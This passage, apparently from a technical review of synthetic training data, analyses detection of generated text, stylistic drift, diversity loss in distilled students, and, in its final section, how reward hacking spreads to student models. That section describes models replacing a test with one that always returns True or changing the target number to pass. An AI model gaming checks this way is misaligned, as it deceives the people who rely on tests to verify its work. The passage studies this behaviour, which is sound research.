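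But the test included no untuned version of GPT-4, so the higher scores could also come from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model to prefer ChatGPT's answers to human ones. The resulting detector also detected text from OLMo 7B SFT, which had only supervised fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 94% to 99%. They suggest that supervised examples already reflect human preferences.

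The human texts may also have been at a disadvantage. In both human–model pairs printed in the paper, the human text stops mid-sentence while the generated one reaches an ending. An unfinished story could reasonably receive a lower reward regardless of who wrote it.

The reward score worked less well outside fiction. Averaged over stories, news and answers to biomedical questions, its AUROC for GPT-4 was 79.0%, which implies about 72% for the news and biomedical texts. For Gemini Pro the average was 64.1%. The average log-probability under a small language model, a simple measure of predictability, reached 82.1% for GPT-4 on the same three kinds of text. Since raters tend to favour predictable text, the reward score may partly measure predictability.

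In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model on a benchmark of mostly complete texts from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. Its AUROC was 70% to 73% in the three main tests. Two other reward models, which do well at predicting preferences, scored between 45% and 51%, no better than guessing. So tuned text doesn't score above human text on every reward model, and the original result depended partly on the choice of model and texts.

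Their own method replaces the reward model with two language models, one tuned and one not. Rearranging the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives the reward as a log-ratio of probabilities, apart from a scale factor and a constant:

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its base version. With the two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, this score reached an AUROC of 97% to 98% in the same three tests, even though neither version wrote any of the test texts. With a Gemma pair, it reached 85% to 88%. Tuning a small Llama model apparently shifts its probabilities in much the same direction that separates other companies' models from human writers.

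The method's name, "implicit reward model", suggests more than the method can show. Any two language models give a log-ratio, including a base model and a copy fine-tuned on examples with no reward at all. The score therefore captures everything that happened between the two versions. Averaged over human text, it equals

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $h$ is the distribution of human text. A negative average would mean that tuning moved the model away from human writing, which is a more useful thing to know about a generator than whether a classifier can catch it.

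### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared models with people on 66 features of grammar and style defined by the linguist Douglas Biber. They took 12,000 human texts from fiction, news, academic writing, blogs, scripts and speech, and split each into two chunks of about 500 words. They gave each model the first chunk, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second chunk. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 at two sizes.

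The tuned models wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style in every genre. They used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. One of GPT-4o's sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o also used about twice as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", and about half as many passives without a named agent. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates on these features. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

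A person's writing also varies from page to page, so a ratio should be reported with a measure of normal variation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accounts for this variation by dividing the gap between model and human by the standard error of the differences between consecutive human chunks. Reinhart's effect sizes serve a similar purpose. GPT-4o's excess of participial clauses is 1.38 standard deviations of the differences between paired texts, so it is large as well as consistent.

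Some differences existed before tuning. Llama 3's base versions joined clauses with conjunctions more often than people did, and used fewer softening words such as "barely" and "nearly". Both patterns remained after tuning, while GPT-4o showed the opposite patterns. The base models also repeated themselves, with one text containing the name "Deborah" 308 times.

A classifier that weighed the features separately distinguished base-model text from human text with about 75% accuracy, and did much better on the tuned models. Classifiers that could combine features typically reached 93% to 98%, though base-model text was still the hardest to detect.

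The largest differences were in vocabulary. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. GPT-4o used both words even in news reports and academic papers, where they stand out more than in a novel, so part of the drift is that the genres have become more alike. The drift also affects phrases that few readers would notice. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports 2,787 uses of "one of the most" in its large generated corpus and 870 in the large human one.

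Generated text differs from human writing even when the model starts from human text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a language model contained half as many pronouns as people's own essays, and 33% more adjectives. Even when the models made only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while people revising essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The missing pronouns often belonged to arguments from personal experience, which the models replaced with impersonal ones. Synthetic data made by having a tuned model lightly rewrite human text is therefore likely to differ from the original in content as well as style.

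### How much human feedback explains

To find the source of the overused words, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and compared the continuations. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the tuned one, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also more common in its text than in the human abstracts.

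The ratios are unreliable for rare words, since a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. "Radar" is also on the list, because several abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept to the subject. The overall pattern is still clear and includes 28 of the 32 words earlier studies had named as typical of language models.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They had the tuned Llama write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts, and chose 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, to resemble the workforce AI companies often hire for such ratings. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

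A preference that slight, with odds of 1.10 to 1, would be enough to matter, because the KL-penalised optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 they become 2.6 to 1, and at β = 0.03 about 25 to 1, close to the 29-fold rise of "underscore". These figures probably overstate the effect on any single word, because the raters were comparing versions that differed by several words at once.

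The preference is less certain than the paper suggests. A simple test that treats all the ratings as independent puts the probability of a result this far from even at under 1%. But the paper also fits a regression that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, and its standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points. The paper tests the regression's average of 52.4% against zero, although no preference would give 50%. The average is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

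"Nuanced" is a further difficulty because it had the largest rise of any word, yet when the version with more of the listed words contained it, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had become conspicuous, as "delve" had. This is possible, since the raters who shaped Llama worked earlier and might have reacted differently to the word.

Juzek and Ward also assume that supervised fine-tuning doesn't cause overuse, because nobody has shown that it does. But in Olmo, "serendipity" became more common after supervised fine-tuning and less common after direct optimisation, which suggests that the assumption is unsafe. There is strong evidence that tuning as a whole changed the vocabulary, but only weak evidence that human raters wanted the change.

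### Opinions and decisions

Synthetic data can also misrepresent what people think. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of real respondents. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other.

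Even base models can be far from matching people's opinions. In Suh's study, the answers of the base model Llama 2 7B differed from those of real respondents by 0.173. Giving every answer the same probability produced a difference of 0.178, so the model did hardly any better than a guess that ignored the question. Two random samples of real respondents differed by only 0.031. These are old models, but the difference was still 0.138 for the larger Llama 3 70B. Tuned models seem to be worse still. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites Suh's study as finding that they are far less accurate than base models at predicting opinions without examples.

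Part of the tuned models' disadvantage probably comes from giving one answer where people give several. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, when asked each survey question 300 times, gave almost exactly the same answer every time, with an average entropy of 0.016. But the prompt asked for the answer of "an average adult respondent", and always giving the most common answer is a sensible way to follow that instruction.

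Tuned models are worse at predicting people in only some settings. Shapira and colleagues gave 120 pairs of base and tuned models the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They measured how well these probabilities correlated with people's choices. The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted better, leaving out pairs with unusable predictions.

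| Human decisions | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a sum of money over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Believing a seller over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two simple games repeated for 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Simple games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal happened within games. In the first round of the money-splitting game, the tuned model predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the tuned model in 4. The history of play seems to matter, and Shapira and colleagues point to people's habits of returning favours, retaliating and building a reputation.

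The prompt format doesn't explain the difference. Base models still won about five to one whether both versions received plain text or both received the tuned model's chat format. With prompts to predict what a human would do, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in the two games tested. Tuning also doesn't seem to have simply damaged the models, since it improved their predictions for one-off decisions.

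The paper's explanation is that tuning replaces what people do with what raters approve of. In terms of the reweighting formula, retaliation and bluffing have low rewards, so tuning makes them rarer. This explanation fits the repeated games, but it fits the one-off games less well. In the one-off games, tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly than base models' (0.41 against 0.28) with the Nash equilibrium, the solution in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that solution is to betray the other player, which a rater looking for kindness would be unlikely to reward. Perhaps tuning favours textbook answers in general, not only polite and cooperative ones.

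Another limit is that correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the predictions. A model that put the chance of acceptance 20 percentage points too high at every decision would have the same correlation as one that got it right. So the results show which models track changes in human behaviour, but they don't guarantee that a base model would produce realistic proportions in a synthetic dataset. The human players also faced AI opponents, though most didn't know it. Still, a developer who used a tuned model to simulate customers haggling or colleagues falling out should expect the simulations to contain too little of the behaviour that makes real disputes hard to settle.

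### Reasoning text

Checking the final answer does not constrain the wording of the trace, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Little else constrained that wording in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model, had a coefficient of only 0.001, and DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model.

The resulting traces were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the mixing arose because the base model was trained mainly on English and Chinese text. That would explain which languages appeared, but it doesn't show whether switching helped the model reach correct answers or spread by accident.

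DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward directly to R1's other rewards, equal to the share of words in the target language. A reasoning trace with 90% of its words in the target language therefore loses 0.1, while a wrong answer loses 1. Mixing languages to that extent would still increase the expected total reward if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. The language-consistency reward measures only which language the words are in, so nonsense written entirely in the target language receives the full amount.

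The reward itself reduced performance only slightly, but the total effect on performance of making the text legible is harder to estimate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad and 75.8% on graduate-level science questions, while the finished R1 scored 78.8% and 71.5%. But R1 did slightly better on AIME 2024 and much better on programming, scoring 65.9% on one coding test against R1-Zero's 50.0%. The two models differ in far more than readability, including R1's additional training on worked examples and general tasks, so none of these gaps can be attributed to readability.

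In the last stage of training, DeepSeek scored only R1's final summary for helpfulness, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Different rewards therefore shaped the two parts of R1's output. Training pushed the summary towards pleasing a preference model, and the reasoning mainly towards being correct, harmless and in one language. A style measurement that combines the two parts would describe neither very well.

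DeepSeek also filtered the traces it used to train its smaller models, removing those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the raw output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". For some of the other examples, such as writing tasks, it told the model to write its reasoning in short paragraphs, in a conversational tone and without technical formatting. Human annotators then checked the results for accuracy. Some of the friendly, informal voice in these data therefore comes from DeepSeek's design decisions rather than from human writers or the correctness reward.

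Filtering out unreadable answers can change which questions remain in the data, as well as how the answers read. Suppose 90% of the right answers to an easy question are readable, but only 20% of those to a hard one. If the generator finds five right answers to each question, the filter has a 33% chance of removing all five for the hard question and almost no chance of doing so for the easy one. Koller's finding that language drifts most on new kinds of task makes this pattern plausible, but DeepSeek does not report how many traces it removed or from which questions.

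Filtering by language and paragraph length also misses deeper problems. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some ask people whether they can interpret the reasoning, and others ask an AI judge whether it can be followed or whether it contains meaningless text. A reasoning trace could pass all of these tests sentence by sentence and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. This matters for synthetic data because the student model is often much weaker than the generator.

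It is also unclear what human text to compare a model's reasoning with, because people publish finished solutions and throw away their rough work. DeepSeek similarly complains that human-written answers often leave out reflection and checking. A model that writes "wait" and redoes a calculation looks far from natural data when compared with published solutions, even if the people who wrote them did the same thing on scrap paper.

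## What students gain and lose in accuracy and variety

Training on a tuned generator's selected outputs often makes a student much more accurate, and can even make it more accurate than the generator. But the student may also give fewer different answers. In one detailed comparison, copying two tuned teachers reduced a model's variety more than reinforcement learning did, although the experiment can't show whether the teachers' own reward training was the cause. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, and with too few examples it can leave outputs more varied than the data they imitate.

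### How a student can beat its generator

A student's training examples can be better than the generator's typical output because the developer chooses which outputs to keep. If a generator answers 40% of questions correctly and a check removes every wrong answer, all of the student's examples are right, though the student may still make mistakes.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its top answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of new matrices. When it generated 50 likely answers per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the most probable of the 50 was that close for only 19.2%. The model could often produce a good answer, but its probabilities didn't reliably identify which one was good, so it needed an outside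 checker.

Real checkers make mistakes, and Feng and colleagues worked out how many a student can tolerate. Suppose every example has one of two labels and the generator gets a share $p$ of them wrong. The checker keeps a right label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept data if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which rearranges to

$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

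If the share of the generator's labels that are wrong is below a threshold, a simple classifier trained on unlimited data provably becomes perfectly accurate. Above the threshold, it learns the exact opposite of the truth. Without a checker to filter the labels, the threshold is 1/2. A checker that keeps every right label and half the wrong ones raises it to 2/3. A generator that is wrong 60% of the time could then train a perfectly accurate classifier, even though 43% of the kept labels would still be wrong.

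This theory may not fit reward models well, because their errors are often in the same direction. If a reward model overrates long answers, training the student on more data will only make it write long answers more consistently.

The eigenvalue task supports the general idea. A student trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from, did worse than the generator. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. Students began to beat the generator at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, when the checker let through 54% of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, which is about 0.80, so the match is loose. At that point, only about a third of the kept answers were right. Perhaps right answers didn't need a majority because the wrong ones were scattered over many values.

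They also tried news summaries. They trained Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a dataset of human-written summaries, then had it summarise every article in the dataset. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A student trained on these scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. However, the test score also measured word overlap, so the student may not have improved in any other way.

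Llama 3, fine-tuned on the same task, wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was worse at selecting summaries for training. Its selections were about as useful as a random choice, while Llama 2's own selections produced a student that beat the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn. Its selections also drew on articles that the generator had never trained on, which gave the student new information to learn from.

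### Scores of DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek's six students show how much accuracy selected data can transfer. Of their 804,745 training examples, 49% were maths, 26% code and 22% general tasks, with about 1% each for science and logic. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on its first attempt, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Easier maths (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science | Coding |
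|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

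Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o on both maths tests, though it did much worse on science and coding. None of the students matched DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024 and 40.2 on coding, while the student of the same size scored 72.6 and 57.2. For a model this small, training on a strong generator's outputs worked better than reinforcement learning and took less compute. But DeepSeek didn't train a student on unfiltered outputs or on the outputs of an untuned generator, so its results can't show how much of the gain came from selection.

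The students still gave varied answers to hard questions. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME question raised the 7B student's score from 55.5 to 83.3 and the 1.5B student's from 28.9 to 52.7, which could only happen if they sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

### What copying did to Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety a model loses at each training step. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times.

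The versions are the base model and three lines of models trained from it:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then had DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** had the same three kinds of training, but its 2.2 million supervised examples came from more sources, including several GPT models, and left out the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** is a set of six models that had only reinforcement learning, each with its own reward or length of training.

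The table shows how much of the base model's semantic variety remained after each step, averaged over the tasks. Semantic variety here is the mean distance between the embeddings of the 16 answers, leaving out any visible reasoning.

| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

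Think lost 62% of its variety at the supervised step and hardly changed after that. Instruct lost 38% at that step, then nearly half of what remained during DPO and reinforcement learning, so both ended with about the same variety.

How much variety is lost depends on the measure. For short stories, the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different outputs, fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in the final Think model. But Think's stories used a wider range of word sequences than the base model's, and a classifier detected almost as many contradictions among them. The headline figures use the mean distance between pairs of outputs, which did relatively badly when Su and colleagues compared measures of variety. An AI judge rated Think's stories above the base model's 97% of the time, so someone reading only one story would probably prefer Think's.

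The Instruct line's supervised step started from the Think model after that model's supervised step, rather than from the base model. Training on the broader data therefore raised variety, from 38% of the base level to 62%. This suggests that more varied sources can undo some narrowing, but it isn't a clean comparison of the two datasets because they were applied to different models.

RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it seems for optimising a model directly instead of copying optimised ones. Most of the RL-Zero models had learned much less than the final Think model, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model got 56% right at the first attempt, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, and the final Think model 93%.

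One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, did learn a lot. Its share of working programs on the programming test HumanEval rose from under 20% to about two-thirds. The average distance between its working programs, measured with embeddings designed for code, was 0.124, compared with 0.126 for Think and 0.168 for the base model. This is only one model on one test, but it suggests that RL-Zero's advantage would shrink if the models had learned the same amount.

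Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss of variety to its narrow data, and advise against using only one or two teachers when variety matters. Olmo 3 did lose more variety from copying a few optimised teachers than from being optimised directly. However, no line of models learned from equally few unoptimised teachers, and Instruct's GPT sources had been tuned too. Training on 2.3 million solutions written by two people might also have produced a narrow student. A better test would compare students trained on the same two teachers' answers to the same prompts, before and after the teachers' reward training. The study tested 13 models, all versions of Olmo, so it also doesn't show whether Think became narrower than its teachers or just as narrow.

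### Losing wrong answers and losing different right ones

A loss of variety does no harm if the missing answers were all wrong. To check whether the right answers had also become less varied, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance among all 16 answers, then among the right ones alone. On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among right answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the loss remained after excluding wrong answers, so the right solutions had become more alike.

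The paper's own estimates of this share vary widely by task: 57% to 64% for maths, 83% for IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 38% for the programming test MBPP, and under 10% for HumanEval. These figures are rough. Recalculating the MBPP share from the paper's results for the base and final Think models gives 65%, not 38%. The measure also requires at least two right answers to a problem, so the base model's figure probably comes mostly from easier problems.

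When right answers are more alike, repeated attempts are less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had less room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. Taking the most common answer added 15 points to the RL-Zero model's score and 7 to Think's.

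Despite this narrowing, Think solved more problems than the base model. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 79% of the algebra problems at least once, compared with the base model's 76%, and 60% of the geometry problems, compared with 50%. Semantic variety fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. That loss is harder to justify because many different answers to those prompts can be reasonable.

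### Switching off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's reasoning leads each attempt to the same answer. They started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points, while the distance among answers stayed at about 0.05. Most other tasks showed the same pattern.

A likely explanation is that supervised fine-tuning also trained the final answers. It changed the weights the model uses with or without visible reasoning, so without the reasoning the model loses a way to work out the answer but keeps its learned preference for certain answers. However, Think was never trained to answer without reasoning, so the test may understate how varied the answers from a model built to answer directly could be.

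The paper concludes that switching off reasoning restored variety on none of the tasks, but its results for summaries of Reddit posts contradict this. The distance among answers rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This recovery is of limited value, though, because the summaries also got worse. An AI judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it.

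### Several solutions to each problem

A student can improve on average while getting worse at some problems. Suppose a student solves each of two problems half the time, so it will almost certainly solve both if it gets ten attempts at each. If training raises its success rate to 100% on the first problem and lowers it to 10% on the second, its average first-attempt accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, but its chance of solving the second problem within ten attempts falls to about 65%.

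*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern to unexplained choices in the training solutions. The simplest test is a chain of calculations with a fork near the start, where only one branch leads to the variable in question. The training solutions always took the right branch without explanation. First-attempt accuracy improved steadily, but success over many attempts rose and then fell, because the models became just as confident in wrong branches as in right ones. The decline disappeared when the solutions worked backwards from the target, which removes the choice. Adding a short reason for the choice also prevented the decline.

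The solutions followed a fixed template, so this loss occurred without a reward-tuned teacher. That weakens the case that the teachers' reward training caused Think's narrowing, though results from a made-up puzzle can't establish what happened in Olmo.

How the variety is arranged in the data also matters. Nguyen and colleagues built two training sets for school maths, each with half its solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. One set had only one type of solution for each problem, while the other had both. With further training, success over many attempts fell sharply on the first set but only slightly on the second. A developer with a fixed number of examples may therefore do better to include several different solutions to each problem than to cover more problems.

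The same researchers tested some of DeepSeek-R1's students, whose training data mixed direct answers with longer, self-checking ones. Changing one word near the start of a response could switch a student between the two styles. On arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, making the student start with "Okay" usually led to more checking and raised accuracy by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, starting with "To" gave shorter and more accurate answers. The students had learned both styles but often used the wrong one for the question.

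This suggests a way to recover some of the lost solutions that takes little compute. Nguyen and colleagues took two small models fine-tuned on maths and started each attempt with one of the eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random. Late in training, this solved substantially more problems over many attempts than ordinary sampling. It also did better, particularly with 8 to 32 attempts, than raising the temperature, which makes all word choices more random. Karouzos and colleagues' view that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss therefore seems too strong, at least for small models and problems with a checkable answer.

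### When a student's outputs are too varied

Supervised fine-tuning can also err in the other direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026, measures variety by how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. If $p$ is the distribution the student should imitate and $q$ is the student's own, the collision ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

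A ratio above 1 means the student's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, so two people agree 58% of the time. If a student answers yes 90% of the time, which is 20 percentage points too often, two of its answers agree 82% of the time, giving a ratio of 1.41. If it answers yes 50% of the time, which is 20 points too rarely, the ratio is 0.86.

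The paper splits the average ratio over many training runs into its causes:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\text{variance} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here $b$ is the average error in the student's probabilities, and the variance measures how much those probabilities differ between runs. The first two terms can only make outputs more uniform. The last term is negative when the student gives common answers too little probability, and if it is negative enough, the outputs are too varied.

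Models tend to be too varied when they start with their probability spread widely and are trained on few examples. Small language models trained from random weights were too varied with the smallest training sets, but too uniform with most larger ones. Models that began with a strong preference for common tokens were too uniform.

Before fine-tuning, two established Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied than accepted human solutions to the same problems, while two established Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four closer to the human level. In opinion surveys, three of the four models initially gave less varied answers than people did. The fourth started close to the human level, but small amounts of fine-tuning pushed its ratio of model to human variety as high as 2.22 on one survey before the ratio fell back. With more than about 3,000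 examples, the median ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of the human level.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also proves that the gap between the two match rates can't exceed $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$. For a one-word survey answer, a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1. For a 500-token text with the same divergence per token, the total is 5 nats and the limit is about 2.2, but the gap can never exceed 1 anyway. The limit is therefore useful for short answers but not for essays or reasoning traces.

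The students in these experiments became more human-like because they were imitating people. A student trained on a generator's outputs imitates the generator, so more data should bring its variety closer to the generator's, however narrow that is. Adding generators helps if they disagree. If two generators each always give the same answer to a question, but differ from each other, two answers from a student that copies both equally will match half the time. With five such generators, they will match a fifth of the time. But Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar as answers from a single model, so using five generators may add much less variety than this example suggests.

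## How students acquire reward hacking and other hidden traits

A student model can learn reward hacking from a generator that does it, even if only about 1% of the training examples show it. The student may at first do it so rarely that nobody notices, until later reinforcement learning makes it common. Some traits also pass to a student through data in which a reader can find no sign of them, but much less reliably.

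### A test that the model can rewrite

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which cheating is easy to do and to measure. The model gets a few numbers and must combine them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. If the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57, one solution is 83 − 10 − 96/6. The model receives two Python files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns edited versions of both.

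The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The researchers used the true reward only for measurement. An output with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as a cheat. On the problem above, one trained model wrote that a search had found no solution, then replaced the test with a function that always returns True. Another calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 equals 175, so it changed the target to 175.

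To make training data, the researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, with summaries of its reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were cheats. The model occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to.

Filtering by test result is common practice. Here, o4-mini failed to solve about 590 problems honestly, and the filter removed the roughly 400 answers that failed the test but kept the other third, which passed by cheating. No filter that relies on the same test can remove successful cheats, because they pass it by definition.

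### From one in a hundred to nearly all

Khalifa and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the proxy reward and a basic formatting reward. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the o4-mini answers and applied the same reinforcement learning. Cheating was still close to zero after fine-tuning, but it rose sharply in several models during reinforcement learning. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely token, and on 85% with ordinary sampling. Qwen3-8B also reached a very high rate. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

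So few examples could matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that it samples. Each training step drew 8 answers to each of 32 problems, or 256 in total. A student that had copied the 1.2% rate would cheat in about three of those answers, while a student that cheated once in a million answers would probably not cheat at all in the whole run. The examples may have done little more than make cheating frequent enough to be sampled.

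The researchers used GRPO, which reinforces rare successes most strongly. A model that cheats when it is stuck, as o4-mini did, therefore gets the most reinforcement for cheating. A cheat has an advantage of about +2.6 if it is the only one of eight answers to pass, compared with about +0.4 if it is one of seven that pass.

The students also copied the type of cheat. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target instead. These are different models, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

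Khalifa and colleagues suggest that larger models were more susceptible, but the training method could also explain the difference. They trained all the weights of the smaller models, but used LoRA for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Llama-3.1-8B's resistance shows that neither size nor LoRA is enough on its own to make a model susceptible. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found large differences between model families. After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used new exploits more often, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to cheat.

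### Share or number of cheats

In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each, replacing honest examples with cheats until cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in all three conditions, though it took longer to reach that rate at 5%. With 5% cheats, the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. With 10% and 20%, both Qwen models reached 45% to 52%.

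They conclude that the share of cheats matters, whereas earlier work on data poisoning found that a fixed number of bad examples is enough whatever the size of the dataset. This experiment alone can't separate the two explanations, because raising the share from 5% to 20% of a fixed set also raises the number from 100 to 400. In the first experiment, Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but in this one it reached 80% after 100 cheats among 2,000. This comparison supports their conclusion, although the larger dataset also gave the model far more practice at solving the problems.

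Honest examples may protect a model that would otherwise learn to cheat on its own. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, apparently the model used in the fixed-size test, cheated on about 60% of problems after reinforcement learning alone, three times its rate after fine-tuning on a set that was 95% honest.

### Cheating on other coding tasks

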